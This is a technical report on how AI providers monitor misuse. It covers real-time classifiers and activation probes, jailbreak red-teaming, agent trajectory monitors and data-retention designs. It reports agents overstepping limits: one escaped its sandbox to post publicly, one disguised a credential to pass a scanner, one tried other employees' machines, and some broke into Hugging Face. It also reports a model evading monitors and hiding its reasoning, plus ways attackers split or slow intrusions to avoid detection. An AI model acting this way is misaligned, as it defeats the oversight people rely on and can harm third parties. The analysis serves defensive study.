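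The copying campaigns were much easier to find than an intrusion would be, because they involved over 16 million exchanges with highly repetitive prompts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A provider that treated everything from that shared infrastructure as one user would have wrongly attributed the laboratories' activity to those customers too.

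The stateful monitor uses similar content to make links, as researchers who study manipulation on social media have long done. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites a framework that connects accounts with unexpectedly similar behaviour, such as shared content or nearly simultaneous posts, but notes that language models make these surface signals easy to avoid. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a system that instead looks within one account for sudden shifts in writing style, which can mean that the owner has sold or automated the account.

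Attackers should find it harder to disguise a shared target than similar wording, because they can describe a task in many ways but their agents still have to reach the victim's machines. If three accounts with no visible connection all work on the same obscure company server, that is much stronger evidence that they are working together than three similar requests to write a login script. A shared target is weak evidence when it is a popular cloud service, and it can be misleading when a company's employees and contractors work on the same system from separate accounts. None of the tests measured how much matching targets would improve detection.

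All of these links require stored records, so they fail if the provider deletes the earlier session before the later one arrives. Magnet can work from a user identifier and a list of yes-or-no marks, which take up almost no space and reveal little about the conversation, while the stateful monitor needs excerpts of the text to review. A person deciding on a ban would still need the original record.

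### Real users and attackers who adapt

Real harmless users sometimes have reason to behave like a coordinated attack, but those in the simulated traffic had none. Thirty students who attempt the same hacking exercise on the same evening will produce similar, moderately suspicious contexts under 30 accounts. Consultancy staff who divide up an authorized test will also produce similar contexts, as will strangers who use a popular security tool with the same built-in prompt. The stateful monitor's rules would send such a cluster for review. The test could not show how often the reviewing model would clear these users, because the test policy forbade all exploit work.

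The simulations also provide little evidence about slow attacks. Researchers can replay an attack and its background traffic in one stream, but an intruder may wait weeks between sessions. A provider has to choose how long a cluster keeps its suspicious contexts. Keeping them longer helps catch slow attacks but also collects more innocent coincidences, much like the ambiguous material that caused false alarms during the red-teaming.

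The largest gap in the evidence from single accounts concerns attackers who adapt. Isak and Dressman assume an attacker who uses only one user identifier and does not try to avoid the detector. The red-teamers did adapt, but they worked on set exercises and faced no real consequences when the monitor caught them. Real attackers might give up after a ban, or they might be more patient and better funded than the six researchers. Attackers could also divide the work among several AI companies, and then no single provider would have enough records to connect the evidence, however good its monitor.

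## Real-time classifiers in deployed systems

AI companies run their fastest monitors while a model is still generating its reply, to stop a harmful answer before the user has all of it. These monitors must classify every customer's traffic within moments, so even a small false-positive rate interrupts many people. Anthropic has published detailed measurements of one such system, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rather than cyber misuse. OpenAI has described its safeguards against cyber misuse at length but has published fewer numbers.

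### Judging a reply as the model writes it

Anthropic's earlier system used two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's output. The output classifier had no access to the prompt, so it could pass an output that looked harmless on its own but answered a harmful question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier.

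The exchange classifier first scores the prompt. As the model generates its reply, the classifier scores the new tokens in batches, using the conversation so far as context. If the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply. Caching keeps the computation manageable.

A user might paste in a password that an agent found on a company's server, and later ask for a command that exports a table. A database administrator would use the same command. A classifier that reads only the reply has only that command as evidence, while an exchange classifier also reads the message with the password. The exchange classifier is in effect a sequential monitor that checks several times within each message.

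Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It cost about 50 percent more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, which used an even smaller model for outputs. The researchers then looked for ways to reduce that cost.

### Probes on the model's activations

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model has already computed the activations to write its reply, so the probe adds very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

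The probe estimates the probability of harm at token t as

pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)

where aₜ stands for the activations, w and b are learned from examples, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number inside the brackets, before the conversion, is the probe's raw score. A single odd token can produce a high raw score by accident, so in training the probe averages the scores over 16 consecutive tokens. In use, it keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.

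Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50 percent throughout that paragraph, since half the examples containing it are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's error in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged raw score and τ is a setting they fixed at 1. A token with an averaged score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Scoring the shared opening as harmless therefore adds almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a large one.

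The probe was compared with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get information about weapons out of the model. It stopped nearly as many of the successful attacks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. The comparison limited conversations to 20,000 tokens, a tenth the length of the 200-step agent run in the earlier cost illustration.

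### What the cascade saved

The final system is a cascade with the probe as its first stage. The probe scores every exchange, and if its score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. It was a shadow deployment, so the system scored traffic without blocking any. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent of all traffic. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 percent of what it received.

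The table compares the four systems tested. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Compute, relative to the earlier pair | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
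| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier cascade | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The headline 40-fold reduction in compute is correct, but its baseline is the system that used the most compute. The final system used about 29 times less compute than the earlier pair. The cascade design accounts for only part of the reduction. In the third row, a newer, more efficient second-stage model alone cut compute threefold, out of a total reduction of 5.4 times. The first stage of that cascade took about a third as much compute to run as the second and passed on about 10 percent of traffic, so by the cascade formula it should account for 77 percent of the cascade's compute, which matches the share the paper reports.

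The claimed drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. But their own version of the original design refused only 0.073 percent, so most of the improvement seems to have come before the exchange classifier and the probe were added. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than either of the two systems immediately before it.

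The refusal rate shows that false alarms affected at most 0.05 percent of queries. The true figure is presumably lower, because some of the refused requests were probably real attacks. This limit is much lower than the rates in the academic tests of split tasks, where a monitor could flag up to 10 percent of harmless runs, but it is measured per query rather than per run. An agent may query the model 200 times in one run, and if errors at a rate of 0.05 percent were independent, about 10 percent of harmless runs of that length would contain at least one.

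### What the red-teaming showed

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours red-teaming the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. They found no universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many forbidden requests) that could get answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. On the earlier pair of classifiers, testers had found four such jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours each.

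The counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the 14 high-risk jailbreaks against the earlier pair and the final system had been spread at random across the queries to both, the final system would have had one or none about 15 percent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the testers' questions and rewards partway through the series, and the systems protected different Claude models. The results are good evidence that the much cheaper final system was not far weaker than the earlier pair, but less convincing evidence that it was stronger.

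Anthropic organized these tests itself, through a program that paid people for successful attacks. Nobody in the program found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the system protected by the two-classifier cascade, but expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

All the training data and red-team questions concerned weapons of mass destruction, so none of these rates applies directly to cyber intrusions. In the weapons tests, the information itself was harmful, so a grader could measure harm by the detail in the answer, but in an intrusion the model may write only short, ordinary commands. The probe's extra flags on scientific requests suggest that a similar probe for cyber misuse would affect security professionals most.

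Anthropic's cyber policy is harder to enforce with a classifier than a ban on questions about nerve agents, because much of the activity it has to classify is allowed for some customers but not others. Activity such as ransomware development is an exception, and Anthropic blocks it on its most capable models.

### OpenAI's layers against cyber misuse

OpenAI rates the most dangerous capabilities of its models as High or Critical. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Since then, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch. It combines three layers: it trains the model to refuse, monitors traffic with classifiers, and later investigates suspicious activity.

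OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the classifiers as a two-tier cascade. A fast classifier first decides whether a message concerns cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a second model reasons about the content, assigns it to a threat category and blocks it if the category is high-risk. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage screens messages by topic, whereas their own looks for attempts to get around the safeguards.

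A topic filter has an advantage in cyber monitoring because it doesn't have to distinguish attackers from defenders and can pass both on to the second, better model. But it also passes on nearly all legitimate security work, so the second model largely determines how many professionals the system interrupts. The filter can also miss some steps of an intrusion, because they don't look like cybersecurity. For example, it may classify a request to export a table and copy it to another address as database administration, and the second model would then never receive the request.

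OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. These monitor the model's activations for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. When a classifier detects such signs, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the reply or lets it continue. An honest user who triggers a classifier sees a pause instead of a refusal. OpenAI uses these classifiers for higher-risk uses of the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and has to train them separately for each model. In August, OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and of Luna, the smallest model, with the same set of safeguards.

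GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. By OpenAI's definition, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers and activation classifiers. The main additions are a model that refuses more reliably, wider context for monitoring some users, and a separate monitor for agents that exceed their instructions.

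### Recall without a false-positive rate

OpenAI measured how many high-risk cases the two-tier system for GPT-5.6 flagged on a test set that specialists had checked.

| What the system read | Recall, cyber | Recall, biology |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 74.9% | 87.7% |
| Model's output | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| Overall | 80.6% | 94.8% |

The test set combined borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. These cases were deliberately hard, so recall on ordinary misuse may be higher. But recall may be lower on undetected misuse, because some of the cases came from misuse that OpenAI had already found.

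If the overall figure counts every case that either check flagged, reading the prompt added less than one percentage point to cyber recall, compared with about five points in biology. That would mean the two cyber checks missed nearly the same cases. If their errors were independent, they would together have caught about 95 percent of cases. An added check helps most when it misses different cases from the existing one, and Cunningham and colleagues found this advantage when they combined a probe with a classifier.

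OpenAI gives no false-positive rate alongside these figures, so readers can't calculate the precision. In the earlier illustration with 100 malicious runs in a million, a monitor with 80.6 percent recall would have a precision of about 14 percent if it flagged 0.05 percent of harmless runs, and 0.8 percent if it flagged 1 percent of them. The results also concern single prompts and outputs, and don't show how early the system would stop an intrusion in progress.

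For Astra, OpenAI tested the monitor on a set built in the same way and describes the second-tier model's performance as comparable to GPT-5.5's. The model's own refusals improved more clearly. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure how often the models refused attack prompts, not the monitor's recall. The gap may also overstate the improvement. In a similar test in the system card, attacking models had written the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, which lowers those models' scores by design.

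### The effect on honest security work

OpenAI says that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for previous models. Better recall could explain the whole increase only if the old safeguards caught very little. If they had caught 20 percent of the harmful activity, a tenfold increase on the same traffic would mean twice as many blocks as harmful actions, so at least half of the blocks would fall on something else, such as dual-use work. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can cause friction for honest users, and lets people in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

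OpenAI has come closest to measuring that friction. It ran the same security tasks with and without Daybreak Blue, a form of access that has looser restrictions for verified defenders, and counted how many the models completed.

| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
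| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A proof-of-concept exploit shows that a flaw is real, which helps defenders decide what to fix first. With standard access, the safeguards stop nearly all work on these exploits. OpenAI's policy deliberately restricts some dual-use work for unverified users, so most of these blocks are not classifier errors in the usual sense, but they still stop penetration testers who lack special access. With Daybreak Blue, both models completed all the tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws.

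These are completion rates on tasks that OpenAI chose. They don't measure what share of real security professionals the system blocks, or how often it blocks people whose work is unrelated to security. OpenAI warned before the launch that Astra's safeguards could interrupt such work too, including long agent runs, and that it expected more friction at first than it ultimately wanted.

### Context from other conversations

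OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine permitted steps from different sessions, accounts and products into a harmful workflow. OpenAI says it assesses cyber risk at the level of the operation or campaign, and has expanded the context its monitors use for accounts it considers higher-risk. For these accounts, Astra also refuses most dual-use requests that it would normally allow.

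This is the deployed counterpart of the monitors with memory in the academic tests, but OpenAI has disclosed much less about how it works. *Path to Astra* doesn't specify how far back the wider context reaches, what share of accounts receives it, or how much it raises recall. OpenAI did test a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations, but the test it describes covered conversations about self-harm and violence.

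The design also depends on first identifying risky accounts, so an attacker who opens a new account for each stage of an intrusion could start each stage under the narrower context.

### Monitoring long-running agents

The classifiers described so far look for harmful requests and replies. OpenAI also monitors whole trajectories to catch agents doing things their users did not ask for. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI built this monitor in response to failures of an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods.

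In one case, the model was supposed to post its results only to an internal chat, but its task instructions also mentioned a public code repository. To post there, the model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. In another case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model, which then disguised the credential and carried on. OpenAI concluded that checking each action could not track what a long series of actions was leading to.

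OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's limits or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. The post does not report the number of runs, recall, false-positive rate or time to detection. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, so it is unclear how many harmful actions there were to catch.

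In one of the misses that OpenAI rated low, the agent noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to the same user's other machines. It then tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. This may be a minor fault when an agent has strayed from its task inside its own company. In an intrusion, however, trying one machine after another is lateral movement, and a monitor that doesn't flag it would miss one of the clearest signs of an attack.

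OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The monitor reads the agent's actions, the conversation and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out as it works. It can pause or end the conversation if it detects a severe problem. However, it runs alongside the agent without holding up each action, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI reports a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. It also monitors Astra's training and evaluation, where an alert triggers a security response to review and interrupt the activity.

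Some requests to OpenAI's API lack an identifier linking them to a conversation. The monitor still checks each request individually, but, as after a context reset, it cannot join them into a trajectory. It also cannot automatically pause the conversation.

A larger limitation for detecting intrusions is that this monitor looks for agents that depart from their users' instructions. GTG-1002's agents did what their operators asked, so the monitor could find nothing wrong with such a run, and the misuse classifiers would have to catch it. The monitor is better suited to cases in which an agent breaks into a system on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did when they compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI says retrospective testing suggests its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident, but it does not say which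 safeguard would have stopped the agents, or at what step.

The chain of thought may also become less useful as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating details. On sabotage tasks, Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to. This makes it harder to interpret another OpenAI result, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra probably behaves better, since it also did better in tests of whether models respect security limits. But if the flags relied on the written reasoning, some of the difference could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

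### What outside testers found

Nearly all of these results come from the companies that built the systems. The main exception is the testing of GPT-5.6 by Britain's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI summarizes in its system card. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing. Some worked for long agent tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits. The testers often found the jailbreaks within hours, and using them did not appear to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but the institute expected further testing to find more like them.

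The testers found weaknesses in the safeguards that 80.6 percent recall on a fixed test set could not reveal. However, they could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they received its verdicts immediately. A real attacker would lack this help, so the results don't show how long an outsider would need to find the same weaknesses.

OpenAI's own automated search had a similar result. With the best universal jailbreak from this search, the model solved 83 percent of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when no safeguards blocked it. It solved 10 percent with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI added further protections. This is one of the few published tests of a deployed system over hundreds of tool calls, so it is closer to a real intrusion than the tests behind the recall figures. But OpenAI had already studied and defended against this attack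 when it measured the final result of zero.

Four private organizations tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's internal search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. The testers, criteria and time spent differed between the two launches, so the results don't show whether the safeguards have become harder to break.

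Comparing the two companies is harder still, because Anthropic's figures for weapons are a refusal rate on real traffic and a count of successful attacks, while OpenAI's main cyber figure is recall on selected cases. A fair comparison would need both systems' recall on the same intrusions, their false-positive rates for whole agent runs and, separately, for authorized security tests, and the number of steps an agent completes before each system stops it. The number of steps matters because a classifier that blocks the final export of data has let the rest of the break-in go ahead.

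## Monitoring stored traffic across sessions

A monitor that compares sessions from different weeks needs a record of them, unlike a classifier that checks each reply as the model writes it and can then discard the text. Some banks, law firms and healthcare companies use AI models under agreements that bar the provider from keeping such records. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each designed monitoring that these customers might accept. Both companies have explained who would hold the data, but neither has said how many attacks its monitoring catches.

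### What zero data retention removes

Under zero data retention, the provider processes a prompt and returns the response but stores neither. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers assess each interaction separately. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example of what this can miss. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect.

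Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI restricts these customers when their suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold, so it must keep some kind of tally. Either company could notice that an account had produced 40 flagged requests in a week. But a tally misses any step that no classifier flags, and it can't show that the password in today's prompt is the one an agent found on a server last Tuesday.

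To make that connection, a monitor needs either the text or details extracted before the text is deleted. Isak and Dressman's detector keeps only such details, as a list of attack components for each user. Anthropic chose to keep the full text.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and responses for its Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days. These models include Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by citing attacks that become visible only across many requests. These include state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work.

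The rule affected only organizations with zero data retention, which could turn on retention in one workspace and leave it off in the others. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log that they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. *API and data retention* allows Anthropic to keep flagged sessions for up to two years.

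Many customers accepted the security argument but could not accept another company holding their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that they would have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts, and that some work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. InfoQ (2026) pointed to teams that had chosen Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, because their data stayed there. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the puzzles, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

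In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but still called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. On 19 August, OpenAI instead reaffirmed zero data retention for its most capable models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing.

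In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the 30-day requirement but lets customers store the data themselves. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. On Bedrock this exemption runs to 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic therefore offered these customers its powerful models for some months without the retention it had called essential. It may have judged them unlikely to attack anyone. But Anthropic lists stolen enterprise credentials among the misuse it has seen, and a thief using an exempt customer's key would be exempt too.

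### The path of an alert

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta on 23 November. Suppose an engineering firm uses it and a thief steals one of the firm's API keys. Over three nights, the thief has an agent look for flaws in another company's servers, log in with passwords it finds there and export a database.

Each request passes through the same real-time classifiers as before. The system then writes an encrypted record to the firm's own cloud storage and deletes its temporary copies. The record can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). The firm controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit log, but its staff cannot read the records directly because the system stores them in a sealed format.

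Automated software then scans a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as offensive cyber work or signs of stolen credentials. In the example, it might connect the unfamiliar target with the passwords reused from one night to the next. On Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud provider runs the software and the data stays in the provider's environment, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* explains.

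If the software detects a pattern, it creates a Safety Case, a short file with the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. The firm can fetch the file from its storage or through an API, and feed it into the system that collects its other security alerts. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot access the transcripts.

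The firm's security team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. The firm has seven calendar days to respond, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. Staff can't read the sealed records directly, so the team may need the firm's own logs to see what happened. A firm without readable logs could have trouble investigating even a correct alert. If the team confirms the theft, it can cancel the key.

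This arrangement works well when the customer is the victim of a thief, a dishonest employee or an agent that has exceeded its instructions. It can also help a malicious customer, because the first person to read the alert may be the attacker. Anthropic would still know the category of harm and could act against the account, but it would have no text to check if the customer denied wrongdoing. Anthropic's choice of which organizations are eligible is therefore an important part of the protection.

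According to its documentation, Anthropic can keep flagged sessions for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention. This rule, listed under "Retention regardless of arrangement", is hard to reconcile with Help Net Security's report that under the new system Anthropic keeps no copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. A customer would want its contract to settle which rule applies.

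### Scan timing, the window and excluded traffic

Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Bloomberg about the scans. The article, carried by Business Standard, calls them "occasional 15-minute scans". This most naturally means scans that last 15 minutes and run from time to time, with an unknown gap between them. If it instead means one scan every 15 minutes, an agent that acts every five seconds could take 180 steps between scans, compared with 17,280 if scans ran once a day. The phrase is unlikely to mean that each scan covers only the last 15 minutes of traffic, because the scans are meant to connect sessions that are further apart.

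The length of the window is also uncertain. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that Anthropic's September announcement doesn't give it. Customers must store the records for 30 days, so a window based on those records alone can't be longer than that. The article also noted that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a meaningful period but didn't show why that period should be 30 days.

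A patient intruder could exploit any such limit. In the earlier calculation, eight sessions with the same weak sign raised the probability of an attacker to 40 percent. If the intruder held one session every ten days, a 30-day window would contain about three sessions, and the probability would reach only 0.27 percent.

Some traffic never enters the customer's store. On Anthropic's own platform, the system covers requests through the Messages API, the standard interface for sending prompts to Claude. Abdullahi says it excludes workspaces set up for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. According to Anthropic, its zero-retention arrangement doesn't cover uploaded files, the containers in which Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, or a feature that connects Claude to outside tools. These features have separate retention rules, and customers can't rely on the API to block them. Anthropic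 does switch off some other features under this arrangement, so its batch service refuses new jobs and its service for hosting agents doesn't run sessions.

How much of an intrusion appears in the stored record can depend on where the agent runs its commands. When Claude works through a command line on the user's machine, the commands and their output are sent in ordinary messages, so they should appear in the record. When it works in one of Anthropic's containers, some of the evidence may be stored elsewhere under different rules. Anthropic may still monitor that data, but a scan of the customer's storage would not include it.

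### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's system is similar. Prompts and responses stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, and automated software looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the data on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. Customers who appeal can choose to share the relevant text.

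| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI |
| What the AI company learns from a flag | Approved reviewers can read the flagged text | An alert and metadata | Category and severity |
| Who checks the text | Anthropic's reviewers | The customer | The customer, who may share it with OpenAI |

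The August preview doesn't specify a window, a scan schedule or a detection method. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not yet public. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses technologies that could let OpenAI's software read the text while its staff cannot. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read. Remote attestation lets an outsider verify which program is running there. Together they could let customers check that staff have no access instead of relying on a promise. Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are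 a problem because a customer who has verified one version of the monitor must decide whether to trust the next. The talk's description presents this as an open area of exploration, so the talk is not evidence of how Private Safety Processing works.

OpenAI is also testing private inference, which according to Business Standard would hide prompts and responses from the company even during processing. Any misuse classifier would presumably have to run inside the same protected area as the model.

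### Restrictions on OpenAI's API accounts

OpenAI already restricts API customers whose traffic looks like cyber misuse. *Cybersecurity checks* sets out the rules for models that the company rates High or Critical in cybersecurity. When suspicious activity passes set thresholds, OpenAI can temporarily withdraw access to the model, and further requests return an error. The rules don't include figures for the thresholds, and OpenAI warns that its systems may sometimes flag legitimate research or defensive work.

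If the customer sends a separate safety identifier for each end user, OpenAI can restrict one user, after a human review and warnings. Otherwise, OpenAI may restrict the whole organization. For example, if a coding service with 5,000 users sends no identifiers and one user uses it to test stolen passwords, all 5,000 could lose access. The restriction lasts seven days unless OpenAI's support staff lift it earlier on appeal.

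This gives developers a strong reason to send identifiers. But the developer creates the identifiers, so someone running a malicious app could invent a new user for every session. OpenAI can still restrict the whole organization, which limits how well this works.

Customers with zero data retention face the same thresholds plus a check on each request. If a classifier flags a request as suspicious, the API may return an error, sometimes in the middle of a response, which makes the service less reliable for these customers. Appealing may also be harder, because OpenAI has no stored text to review and the customer would have to provide it. A security firm that tests its clients' systems and must protect their secrets needs both zero data retention and the more capable cyber models that OpenAI offers through its Trusted Access program. Security firms can apply for the program, but approval doesn't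 automatically include zero data retention.

OpenAI also advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to check each tool call against the approved scope before the agent executes it. If the check is unavailable, the agent should stop. This lets the party that has the rules of engagement decide, and it can prevent a login to the wrong server.

### Privacy against detection

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that hiding data from a company's employees is different from hiding it from the company's systems. The company's own software must still unlock and read the text, wherever it is. When the article appeared, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its exact criteria for unsafe use or published an independent audit, so customers could not tell what would trigger a flag or confirm that the software did nothing else with their data.

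Attackers can also steal stored records, and courts can demand them. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this did not affect its customers with zero data retention, because it had never held their logs. Customers who now store 30 days of conversations will have logs, and the article notes that neither company has addressed whether a court could obtain them in a suit against the AI provider.

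Having customers store the traffic themselves addresses the complaints about outside staff and extra vendors, but not the objection of a customer who wanted no record at all.

The argument for detection is sound in principle, but the public evidence supports only part of it. The gain in recall that Brown and colleagues measured is a good reason to keep some evidence from earlier sessions, but it doesn't show that a monitor needs 30 days of data instead of three, or whole conversations instead of extracts. The benefit also depends on how often intruders work through accounts with zero data retention, and neither company's announcement gives a figure. Even if the figure is low today, it could rise, because a stolen key is more valuable to an intruder if the provider monitors it less.

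Customer-held storage may also weaken the detection it was meant to preserve. Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that compared suspicious text from all of a provider's users. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, each organization has its own store, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe any comparison of text between stores. If a thief split an intrusion across keys stolen from three companies, each store might contain only a third of it. Anthropic could compare the alerts it receives, but only if each part looked suspicious enough to trigger an alert.

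Scanning seems a reasonable trade for a customer that runs many agents and worries about stolen keys, because the alerts directly benefit that customer. The case for scanning is weaker for an organization like the ARC Prize Foundation, which mainly needs to keep a fixed set of questions secret.

### What a late alert can stop

If an agent breaks into a server and exports a database in one evening, a Safety Case the next morning can only help the victim change its passwords and find out what it lost. The review adds delay, and an alert on a Friday evening may wait until Monday.

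Late alerts are more useful against long campaigns, such as the month-long hacktivist one that used stolen keys. If a scan had flagged one of those keys on the second day and its owner had taken the full seven days to respond, the thief would have lost it on the ninth day, about three weeks before the campaign ended. The campaign could still have continued if the thief had other keys.

### The cost to customers

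Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers pay their cloud provider to store, read and transfer the data. Turow expects the storage fees to be "immaterial" relative to what customers spend on cloud storage. A rough calculation supports him. If a company's agents process a billion tokens a day, and each token takes up four bytes, thirty days of records would fill 120 gigabytes. Storing them would cost about $3 a month at an assumed 2.3 cents per gigabyte. If the software read all thirty days of records once a day, transfers would add about $324 a month at an assumed 9 cents per gigabyte. The model itself would cost $150,000 a month at an assumed $5 per million tokens.

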